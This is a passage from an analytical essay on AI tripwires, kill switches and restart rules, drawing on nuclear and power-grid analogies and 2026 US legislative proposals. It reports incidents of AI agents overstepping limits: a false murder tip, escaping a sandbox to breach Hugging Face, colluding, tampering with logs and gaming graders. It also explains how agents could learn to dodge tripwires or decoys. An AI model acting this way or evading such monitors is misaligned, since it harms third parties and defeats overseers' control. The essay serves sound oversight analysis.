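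A mild response is useful only if it interrupts the harm. Suspending program trading does little when everyone wants to sell, as does slowing an agent that needs only one more command to cause the harm.

Stopping one unit instead of the whole fleet can reduce losses even more. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each completing one session a day, and the tripwire fires wrongly in one session out of 10,000. The company will then have a false alarm about once every ten days. If each false alarm stops every copy for one session, the company loses 1,000 sessions, compared with one session if it stops only the copy that triggered it.

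But the copies share their weights, so a fault that makes one of them dangerous probably exists in all of them, and the others may be about to act on it. A compromise is to stop one copy after a single trip and the whole fleet after three in a day. If false alarms are independent, three or more on the same day would occur by chance about once in 18 years. They may not be independent, because a software update that increases every copy's traffic could set off dozens of trips in an hour. The fleet would then stop for a false alarm, but people could quickly trace it to the update. US stock markets also separate the two levels, with limits for individual stocks alongside the market-wide circuit breaker.

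Restarting quickly shortens each mistaken suspension. COMSOL's *ABB AG Uses Simulation to Verify Designs for a More Reliable Recloser* describes how a device called a recloser cuts the current when a branch brushes a power line, then restores it soon afterwards, so the lights only flicker. This works because the branch has usually fallen clear by then.

Aviation has become more cautious about resetting tripped circuit breakers. According to *Circuit Breakers*, on the pilots' website Code7700, one older aircraft manual allowed three resets, but most manufacturers now advise against any reset in flight. They typically allow one attempt, after about two minutes of cooling, if the captain judges that the loss of power seriously affects safety. If damaged wiring tripped the breaker, resetting it sends current through that wiring again.

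Restarting can also happen in stages. After March 2020, CME arranged for stock-index futures to resume trading five minutes before stocks, so that traders would have some idea of prices when the stock market reopened. An AI operator could similarly restart an agent without network access, check what it tries to do and then reconnect it.

Reclosers combine automatic restart with latching by trying to restore power a fixed number of times and then staying open until a technician comes. With a 1-gigabyte upload limit and one automatic restart, many brief false alarms would clear without human intervention, and a thief would get at most about 2 gigabytes before the system latched.

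## What happens when the designers are wrong about the system

When designers calculate misses and false alarms, they assume that the tripwire measures the right thing and that stopping the system helps. They can be wrong about both. Harm may come by a route they didn't list, or build up in steps too small for the tripwire to detect. The tripwire's reading may stop tracking the danger once the system has learned in training to avoid triggering it. The state they regard as safe may itself be dangerous. Incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 involved several of these errors.

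### A route that nobody listed

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude submitted the page's form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

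Claude sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* adds that Anthropic ended the automated test after finding the tip.

A tripwire on the first completed form would have fired before the false murder tip was sent. Browsers use different kinds of request to fetch a page and to send data to a site, and a device that handles the browser's traffic can tell them apart without interpreting the text. But many harmless tasks also involve forms. If one task in 20 did, 10,000 tasks would set off the tripwire 500 times, perhaps once for a false murder tip. The tripwire would then be worthwhile only if letting that task continue did about 500 times as much harm as a wrong stop.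 If a wrong stop costs $1 in computing and checking, the harm would have to exceed about $500, and the harm from a false tip in a murder case probably does.

Designers might not have chosen that condition beforehand. If they had thought of forms, they could simply have added them to the forbidden actions. A list of dangerous conditions has the same gaps as a list of prohibitions if the same people write both. A tripwire that stops everything except page requests would have caught the tip even if nobody had thought of forms.

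Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases and judges their real-world impact minimal. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises one in which a model submitted a real government form after it lost access to the practice copy. A tripwire on contact with any address except the practice copy's would have fired, with almost no false alarms. A tripwire on sending data would have missed two other cases, in which Claude read public data that normally costs money.

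Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is a form of boxing. It stops even harms nobody has imagined, but it prevents Anthropic from testing its models on live websites.

### The July incident at OpenAI

OpenAI's incident began in a test of how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on hard tasks began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server. They reached the internet through that server, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning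 and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents took part in the messaging.

The designers had blocked the direct route to the internet, but they had not foreseen that agents would reach it through the shared server, a permitted service with its own connection.

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to check when several simple conditions would have been met.

| Condition | First met | Time before the break-in | Likely false alarms |
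|---|---|---|---|
| New administrator account on the shared server that staff did not register | 26 June | 15 days | Few: mainly staff who forget to register an account |
| Rapid probing of many internal network ports | 27 June | 14 days | Many: security tests can involve such probing |
| Blocked attempt to reach the internet | 9 July at the latest | More than a day | Many: ordinary programs often look for updates |

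OpenAI has not published false-alarm rates for these conditions, so the last column is a judgement. The first condition looks best. If staff created two accounts a month and forgot to register one in ten, the first condition would cause about two or three false alarms a year. If one test run in 100 contained a program that looked for updates, the third condition would stop 100 of every 10,000 runs.

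The second condition did raise an alert. Staff investigated, traced the activity to the test and advised that the test did not need to stop. A tripwire would have stopped it without their advice. But an earlier stop would have helped only if people had then found out what the agents were doing. OpenAI took the shared server offline on 5 July, after an outage, and resumed the tests two days later, and agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

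Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies three incidents in those runs. That is about one per 47,000 runs, which gives a rough idea of how rare such events are. A tripwire that caught all three and fired wrongly once in 10,000 runs would have produced about 14 false alarms, so about one alarm in six would have been real. If it fired wrongly once in 1,000 runs, only about one alarm in 48 would have been real.

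In those incidents, the designers wrongly believed that their test environment was offline. A tripwire on outside connections might have been triggered as soon as a harmless program checked for an update. Judged only by the danger of that run, this would have been a false alarm, but it would have exposed the faulty set-up before a model did any damage.

OpenAI has since relied mainly on monitors that interpret what agents do. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring, starting with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by AI reviewers and investigators. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the probes are set to catch more even if that means some false alarms, and a random 5% of the activity they don't flag is also reviewed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt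 unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had since tuned its monitoring on this kind of behaviour. A new case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Hugging Face had also detected its intruders partly by interpreting security signals. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company used language models to sort the signals, and that combining them revealed the break-in.

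These monitors alert a person, who decides what to do. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic has gone further in its test environments. It describes a classifier that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Because it ends the task, the classifier works as a semantic tripwire.

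### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Central banks had found that the money supply tracked inflation, but the relationship weakened when they began to base policy on it. Goodhart's law implies that a tripwire reading that tracks danger in an untrained system may stop tracking it once training has rewarded the system for keeping the reading low.

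Because an AI model learns, selection alone can break the link between a tripwire's reading and the danger it is meant to detect, even if the model doesn't know the tripwire exists. Nuclear reactors mostly avoid this problem because their set points monitor physical processes, which don't learn.

Suppose an agent in training works honestly in 90% of its runs, steals data quickly in 9% and steals it slowly in 1%. The tripwire catches only fast theft. In each round, training halves the weight of fast theft because of the trips. Slow theft goes unnoticed and earns slightly better results than honest work, so its weight grows by 20%. After ten rounds, the shares are:

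| | At the start | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 90% | 93.6% |
| Fast theft | 9% | 0.009% |
| Slow theft | 1% | 6.4% |
| Share of thefts that the tripwire catches | 90% | 0.14% |

The number of trips has fallen about a thousandfold, while theft has fallen by only about a third. An operator watching the trip rate would think the problem was nearly solved.

One defence is to keep a second measurement, such as each agent's total monthly traffic, which is useful only as long as nobody trains on it. If trips on the first measurement become rare while the second stays as high as before, the agent has probably learned to avoid the tripwire rather than to stop stealing.

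The same process occurred in OpenAI's incident, with a test score in place of a trip rate. The score was meant to measure skill at exploiting software. Greenblatt reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the result. OpenAI found that complex cheating had also become more common during one of the model's training runs, because successful cheating earned a reward.

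### Harm below the threshold

A limit on each agent does not adequately limit the group. If 1,200 agents may each send 1 gigabyte a day, together they can send 1.2 terabytes a day, enough for all the weights of a large model, without triggering a suspension. The remedy is to count the total data sent over the link they share.

Small thefts can also do serious damage. Two private files that OpenAI lists among the data its agents took were 16 and 731 megabytes, so neither would have reached a 1-gigabyte limit.

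For slow leaks, engineers can borrow the cumulative sum, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory quality control. Let *xₜ* be the data sent on day *t* and *k* an allowance slightly above normal use. The tripwire keeps a score

*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + *xₜ* − *k*)

and fires when the score exceeds a limit *h*. Days above the allowance raise the score and quiet days lower it, but never below zero.

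Suppose a team normally sends 0.7 gigabytes a day and sometimes needs to send 5. Under a plain daily limit of 5 gigabytes, a thief can add up to 4.3 gigabytes every day and take a terabyte in about 233 days. With *k* = 1 and *h* = 5, the same thief sets off the tripwire on the second day. To stay undetected indefinitely, the thief has to average no more than 0.3 gigabytes a day, and at that rate a terabyte takes about nine years. These settings also cause a false alarm whenever the team has two 5-gigabyte days with fewer than ten ordinary days between them.

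Warning signs can accumulate in the same way. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, a monitoring tool reported the port probing on 27 June, and the shared server failed on 4 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the people handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. A rule that suspended the tests after three serious alerts in 60 days would have been triggered by 5 July. But if unrelated alerts arrived at random about once a month, about a third of 60-day periods would contain three or more, so the rule would need a strict definition of "serious".

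### When the safe state is not safe

Some stops work exactly as designed and still end in disaster. Two nuclear accidents show how this can happen.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the reactor's pumps. The reactor was running at low power with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. At 1:23:40 a.m. an operator pressed the emergency button, which drove the rods into the core.

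The upper part of each rod contained boron, which absorbs neutrons and slows the chain reaction. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, hung below the boron. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, above more than a metre of water. When the rod moved down, the graphite pushed this water out before the boron had gone far into the core, so for the first few seconds the rods sped up the chain reaction in the lower core. The extra heat boiled more of the cooling water, which in this type of reactor raised the power further. Within seconds the power surged, the rods jammed and explosions destroyed the reactor.

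A person pressed the button, so this was a kill switch rather than a tripwire, but an automatic trip would have inserted the same rods. Engineers had noticed the effect in 1983, while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. The effect was harmless in ordinary operation because enough rods were already partly inserted. It became dangerous only when the reactor was in an unusual state, which is often the case when an emergency begins.

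Stopping an AI agent could also make matters worse. Large computer systems often include a program that replaces any process that stops. If this program isn't set up to account for the tripwire, it may respond to a suspension by starting a new copy of the agent on another machine with the byte counter back at zero, so each suspension would give the agent a new allowance. Operators have to test the stop under heavy load, during updates and in the middle of tasks, as well as on an idle system, to find such faults.

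At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the stop itself worked. When a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors tripped automatically and the chain reactions ended. But the fuel contained radioactive fragments of split atoms, which go on releasing heat as they decay. A standard approximation gives this decay heat as a share of the reactor's full power:

*P*(*t*)/*P*₀ ≈ 0.066 × [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *T*)^(−0.2)],

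where *t* is the time since the stop and *T* the time the reactor ran before it, both in seconds. After a year of operation, the share is about 6% just after the stop, 1.1% after an hour and 0.5% after a day. Two of the three reactors each produced 2,381 megawatts of heat at full power. A day after the trip, each still produced about 11 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 400 tonnes of water a day.

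The earthquake had cut the plant off from the electricity grid, so diesel generators powered the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the generators and much of the electrical equipment. All three cores melted over the following days. The tripwire had responded correctly to a real danger, but the shut-down reactors were safe only as long as their cooling systems kept running.

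Processes an AI agent has started elsewhere can continue after it stops, much as a nuclear reactor produces decay heat after shutdown. For example, a payment may still go through. Gulf News warns that a quiet dashboard could make people think the problem is over while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

A harness that loses one company's model can also switch to another's. In USA Today, the law professor Thinh Nguyen compares this to a theatre calling on an understudy.

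OpenAI's clean-up shows how long such after-effects can last. The agents had left programs running on Hugging Face's servers that collected new instructions from outside. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that everything using that family of models was off, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. Suspending the earlier agents would not have removed the access keys they had left behind. The day before the clean-up began, agents using a different model came across those keys and used them to regain administrator rights.

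Designers therefore need to plan what must keep working after a tripwire suspends the system. For an agent, that includes a record, stored where the agent can't reach it, of every job, login and payment it has started, and someone who can cancel them. This planning matters most if people come to depend on a system, as Conitzer fears they will, because stopping it could then be a disaster in itself.

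### Systems that know about the tripwire

Like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, an agent that expects triggering a tripwire to end its task has a reason to avoid triggering it, unless its goal is its own shutdown. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

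A tripwire may not even deter such an agent. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to it, suspension is worth 0 and honestly giving up is worth *H*. A forbidden shortcut would finish the task, but the tripwire catches it with probability *q*. The shortcut is then the better choice whenever

1 − *q* > *H*.

If the task is impossible and giving up earns nothing, *H* is 0 and the shortcut is worth trying even at *q* = 99%. This fits the July incident, where 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 (of 898 in the test) that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI now trains models with graders that give credit for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. If that raised *H* to 0.3, honesty would be the better choice once a tripwire caught more than 70% of shortcuts, so this kind of training, a guardrail, can make a tripwire more effective.

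Training a model on cases where it set off a tripwire can also teach it to avoid the tripwire, as the example of fast and slow theft shows. A model that can reason about the tripwire may learn this faster, because it can work out the condition from a few trips and apply it to situations that never came up in training.

One response is to keep the conditions secret. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) provide indirect support for this in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They found that telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference to its behaviour, but telling it what the test measured made a large difference. Results shifted in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or incorrect. By analogy, an agent that knows only that a tripwire exists may behave much as before, while one that knows the condition can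 plan around it.

Keeping a tripwire's conditions secret has two weaknesses. The secret ends when one agent triggers the tripwire and another learns why, which is likely if agents share notes. Agents that guess the conditions wrongly can also do harm. In July, agents read public documents about the test and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. Many agents already had answers that it would have accepted, but they kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy the check they wrongly expected.

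A second reply is to put the sensor and the stop where the agent can't reach them, so that knowing about them doesn't help. The July agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their actions, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The agents could reach the shared server, however, and took control of it more than once. OpenAI is now adding controls meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

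The third reply is to use limits that restrict an agent even if it knows them exactly. These limits apply to the harmful quantity itself rather than to a sign of danger. For example, an agent that stays just below a cap on outgoing data can leak data only slowly. Use of a decoy password is only a sign of danger, so an agent that recognises the decoy and leaves it alone is as dangerous as before. The "deception-based tripwires" in OpenAI's plans may share this weakness.

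Expiring credentials work the same way. A security specialist quoted by IT Brew recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". During the July incident, agents obtained some access tokens that were valid for a year. One-hour tokens would have forced the agents to renew their access repeatedly, giving the operator a chance to refuse each time.

Such limits exist only for harms that operators can measure, which excludes bad advice.

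### Guardrails under the same errors

Guardrails can cover situations that nobody listed, because they depend on meaning. Some agents in the July incident refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Others had doubts but carried on after a message from another agent appeared to give permission. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. That is a large effect for a method that depends on the model's cooperation, but OpenAI tested it on a kind of attack the company already knew about.

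| Error | Guardrails | Tripwires |
|---|---|---|
| Harm comes by an unlisted route | Trained dispositions may cover it; a written list of prohibitions will not | Miss it, unless they permit only listed actions and stop everything else |
| The measurement stops tracking the danger | Fail if the model learns to satisfy the classifier or grader | Fail if the condition is only a sign of danger; a cap on the harmful quantity still limits the damage |
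| Harm builds up in small steps | Often miss it when they judge one message or action at a time | Miss it below the threshold; running totals across all agents slow it down |
| The safe state is not safe | Refusing can cause harm, but the system keeps running and people can redirect it | A correct stop can cause harm or leave it running elsewhere |
| The system tries to avoid the safeguard | Fail if it hides its aims or finds wording that passes | Fail if it recognises a decoy or can reach the sensor; a cap outside its reach still holds |

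## After the stop: who restarts the system and who sets the conditions

If somebody restarts the same system after a stop and lets it carry on, the stop has only delayed the harm. Suppose a tripwire catches 99% of dangerous sessions, but after half of those trips the operators raise the limit and the agent finishes what it was doing. The tripwire then prevents only about 50% of the harm. A cruder tripwire that catches 60% would prevent more if every trip led to an investigation that found the danger.

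### Restart rules

Conitzer points out that if his shutdown-seeking AI switches itself off, its operators may turn it back on and make the switch a little harder to reach. He notes that the same problem applies to any method that relies on stopping a system after a worrying sign. He thinks a restart could make sense if people first studied the event and learned something that made them comfortable continuing. Restarting immediately with a harder route to the switch would make the original safeguard pointless. He also fears an arms race in which developers keep strengthening the inner sandbox because they want the AI to work instead of shutting down. He expects that a dangerous ability nobody anticipated will eventually appear, even if developers deal with the specific cause each time.

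If operators raise an upload limit by 10% after every trip, the limit will have more than doubled after eight trips and will be nearly ten times the original after 24. Each increase looks modest, and the people who approve the last one may never have seen the calculation behind the original limit.

The suspended system may also influence the decision. Conitzer considers a scheme in which people look at an AI's work only after shutting the AI down, and warns that the AI might have designed the work to trick them into reactivating it with fewer restrictions. Reviewers should therefore rely on records that the agent could not write, such as logs from a separate network device, and treat the agent's own notes with suspicion.

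Nuclear regulators learned from two events at the Salem plant in New Jersey how much depends on the review before a restart. On 25 February 1983, one of the plant's reactors received an automatic signal to shut down, but neither of the two breakers that should have released the control rods opened. Operators shut the reactor down by hand within half a minute. Investigators then found that the breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier. An operator had pressed the manual shutdown button at almost the same moment, so nobody noticed the failure before the plant restarted.

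The US regulator, the NRC, responded by requiring every plant to have a programme for reviewing unplanned shutdowns. The plant has to set out in advance:

- the criteria for an acceptable restart;
- who carries out the review, and with what training and authority;
- which records they use, and how they compare the event with the plant's expected behaviour;
- when the event needs an independent assessment, and how to preserve the physical evidence.

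After an ordinary trip, the plant's own staff can decide to restart once they have completed this review. But if the reactor has exceeded a safety limit, which is set to protect the barriers around the radioactive material, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. The operator may not resume operation until the NRC authorises it.

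AI companies would need to copy this division because they can't investigate every trip in depth. The tripwire in the earlier example fired about 10,100 times in 100 million sessions. At one hour per review, checking them all would take one person more than five years of work. Staff could clear trips with a known and harmless cause, such as a scheduled backup, after a short check. People outside the team whose work had stopped would investigate unexplained trips. An outside body would have to approve the restart if the system had crossed a limit meant to prevent severe harm, or if the tripwire itself had failed. In every case the old limit would stay in force unless somebody separately justified a new one, so that people who wanted to resume work could not change the limit just by getting a restart approved.

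### Tripwire capabilities and company thresholds

AI companies also make promises about tripwire capabilities, dangerous abilities whose appearance is meant to prompt action. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) places them in "if-then commitments": if a model has capability *X*, protections *Y* must be in place, and the company will delay the model's development or release if necessary to ensure this.

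With a tripwire capability, people have to test the model, interpret the results, and decide whether it has crossed the threshold and whether to act. Weeks may pass between the first warning and a decision. This approach can cover dangers that a byte counter would miss, but unlike an automatic tripwire, it takes effect only if people decide to act.

Companies began publishing such thresholds in late 2023. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had relatively detailed frameworks, but none had explained how it arrived at its thresholds. Karnofsky proposed five criteria for choosing them:

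1. The capability is part of a plausible account of how harm would happen.
2. Reducing the risk could require difficult protections. If a cheap fix exists, developers can apply it at once and need no commitment.
3. Without those protections, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
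4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The third criterion excludes some serious harms. AI useful for large-scale fraud might not qualify, because early cases could lead banks to improve their defences before losses became large enough.

Karnofsky's six candidates include advising a non-expert on how to produce and release a biological or chemical weapon, greatly increasing the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research. To make them testable, he pairs them with "limit evals", the hardest evaluations anyone could run in practice. In one, the AI guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. A dangerous model might fail deliberately. If a model succeeds, no remaining practical test could show that it lacks the dangerous ability,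 so Karnofsky thinks developers should arguably assume that it may have that ability.

Some US states have since made parts of this system compulsory. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and manage safety incidents, and Illinois and New York have similar laws. The California law lets companies choose their own thresholds.

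Anthropic tested this arrangement in November 2026. Its policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing for prospective investors on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

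The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that commitment and relied more on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Under the new approach, meeting a threshold mainly obliges the company to explain how it manages the risk and does not trigger a halt.

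Anthropic let the evaluation organisation METR check its assessment using internal data. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

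A threshold that covers expected progress can take effect before the danger arrives, and Anthropic did announce that it had met one when it could have argued that current models fell short. But the company also wrote the threshold, measured its models against it, revised the consequences and decided how much of the evidence the public could see, whereas a reactor operator controls none of these alone.

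### Who could order a stop under the US proposals

Three proposals from 2026 would change who holds this power, or at least require that somebody can use it.

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It covers systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The rules could also call for milder steps, such as throttling the model or switching to an older version.

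The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
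- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these triggers a stop automatically, and few could. Officials can count deaths and financial losses only after the harm has occurred. An access log could record that a model had reached its own weights without permission, which the bill gives as an example of lost control. To identify a hidden intention or an unintended goal, someone has to interpret the system, which raises the same difficulties as a semantic tripwire.

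After an order, the bill requires the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which makes it possible to investigate and reverse the suspension later. Federal officials must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The bill does not require a drill beforehand, so the first test of a shutdown could come during an emergency. It also has no rule for restarting the model and doesn't specify when an order ends, what the company must fix first or who may lift the order.

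The July breach of Hugging Face might not have counted as a covered incident, because the definition excludes events inside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that break into another company's servers are still inside a test. An automatic suspension triggered by outside connections would apply either way.

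Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. It would require companies that sell advanced AI models in the United States to build in a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul blocked it. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause further delay. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes Kennedy as seeing "no appetite" for AI regulation among his Republican colleagues.

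In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told California agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how the state could require a kill switch and outside evaluation of AI companies. The order did not give anyone the power to stop an AI system. CalMatters notes that Newsom vetoed a bill with similar requirements, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024.

The agencies' recommendations go further than the order. State officials could halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They could act before any harm occurred, whereas the federal bill's emergency power begins only after an incident. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw it once the imminent danger had passed. The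 state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

This at least covers the end of a stop, which the federal bill does not cover. But "the danger has passed" is a weaker test than the NRC's. At Salem, the breakers were still broken after the first shutdown, even though the immediate danger had passed.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's order and recommendations |
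|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order a stop | Secretary of Homeland Security; companies can also stop their own models | The company | Nobody under the order; state officials under the recommendations |
| Automatic trigger | None | None reported | None |
| Who verifies that the stop works | Federal officials, after an order | No outside body reported | Developers would demonstrate it; licensed auditors would test models |
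| Rule on restart | None | None reported | Officials would withdraw the order once the danger passed |
| Status | In a House committee on 26 November | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September | Legislation drafted, not passed |

The two federal bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership that month, wants a vote before the term ends. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom wants California lawmakers to approve the new powers within 30 days, before he leaves office.

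Other federal proposals use similar language. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, on the trade blog Bureau of AI, objects that California's "emergency" and the "serious and immediate danger" in the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, call for judgement rather than measurement. The objection is correct, so whoever holds the power will have to decide under pressure what counts as enough evidence.

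### Abuse, commercial pressure and the missing button

A government could use its power to stop dangerous AI systems against harmless ones for political reasons. It could halt a company that had criticised it, or threaten to do so to obtain concessions. Fox News notes that the House bill could give Washington "significant new power" over the largest AI companies. Broad grounds for stopping a system make abuse easier. For example, almost any surprising output could count as evidence of an unintended goal.

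The bill includes some checks. The order must be proportionate, and the Secretary has to report the reasons to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and can also go to a federal appeals court. But the request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request is denied. A company that files at the last moment could therefore spend a week under a mistaken order before its request is decided.

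Attackers could misuse the power as well. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill would give officials no direct access to companies' servers. The company would carry out each order itself, so a hacker inside a government network could not directly switch off the country's AI services. A forged order might still work if the company's staff had to act within minutes and had no reliable way to check it. A signed order containing a fresh random number, like the licences for embedded off-switches, would make forgery much harder.

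Leaving the power with companies avoids most of this, but the people who decide then work for the business that loses money during a stop. Some of that commercial pressure is visible in public statements. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN. Any of these companies could have slowed down alone. Their call for an industry-wide slowdown suggests that each feared losing ground to the others, though they may also have thought that one company's restraint would achieve little.

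Fines can counter commercial pressure only if they are large enough. Defying an emergency order under the House bill would cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earns $500 million a year from its model, the minimum for the bill to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would far exceed the revenue it would lose by shutting the model down. Above $7.3 billion a year, daily revenue exceeds the maximum fine, and defiance would cost less than a full shutdown if money were the only consideration. The government could also ask a court to force the company to comply.

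Outside auditors face a milder version of the same pressure. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies because they want to keep working with them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the California recommendations suggest state officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. An auditor who certifies a company's tripwire would then not depend on that company for the next contract.

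Some critics think the debate over who holds the switch wrongly assumes that a single switch exists. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that companies can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many. This objection applies more to the name "kill switch" than to the House bill, which lists several separate abilities a company must maintain. It also matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, where a single gateway can cut off every agent.

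The objection is much stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. An order to the original developer would have no effect on those copies. Rep. Ted Lieu has acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect such models, according to an article posted by his office.

### Whether conditions fixed in advance help

Fixing the condition in advance makes the power to stop a system harder to abuse. If the rule is that a system stops after sending 100 gigabytes to unapproved addresses, an official can't order a stop at 10 gigabytes, and a court can later check the logs. A standard like "imminent danger" gives a court far less to check. The official could still abuse the power by setting an absurdly low limit, but would have to do it openly, for every company, before knowing whom it would affect.

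Fixed conditions offer less protection against attacks, because outsiders can still deliberately push a company over a known limit. Protection against this has to come from stopping only the affected part of a service and reviewing the stop quickly, since the attacker benefits from every hour the system stays off.

Commercial pressure is easiest to resist when nobody has to decide anything at the critical moment. A relay trips regardless of how much revenue the halt will cost. People still decide where to set the limit and when to restart, so the pressure shifts to those two decisions, and false alarms add to it. Anthropic's thresholds show the problem with setting the limit, because a company that can revise its own policy can change the consequences of a threshold before it meets the condition.

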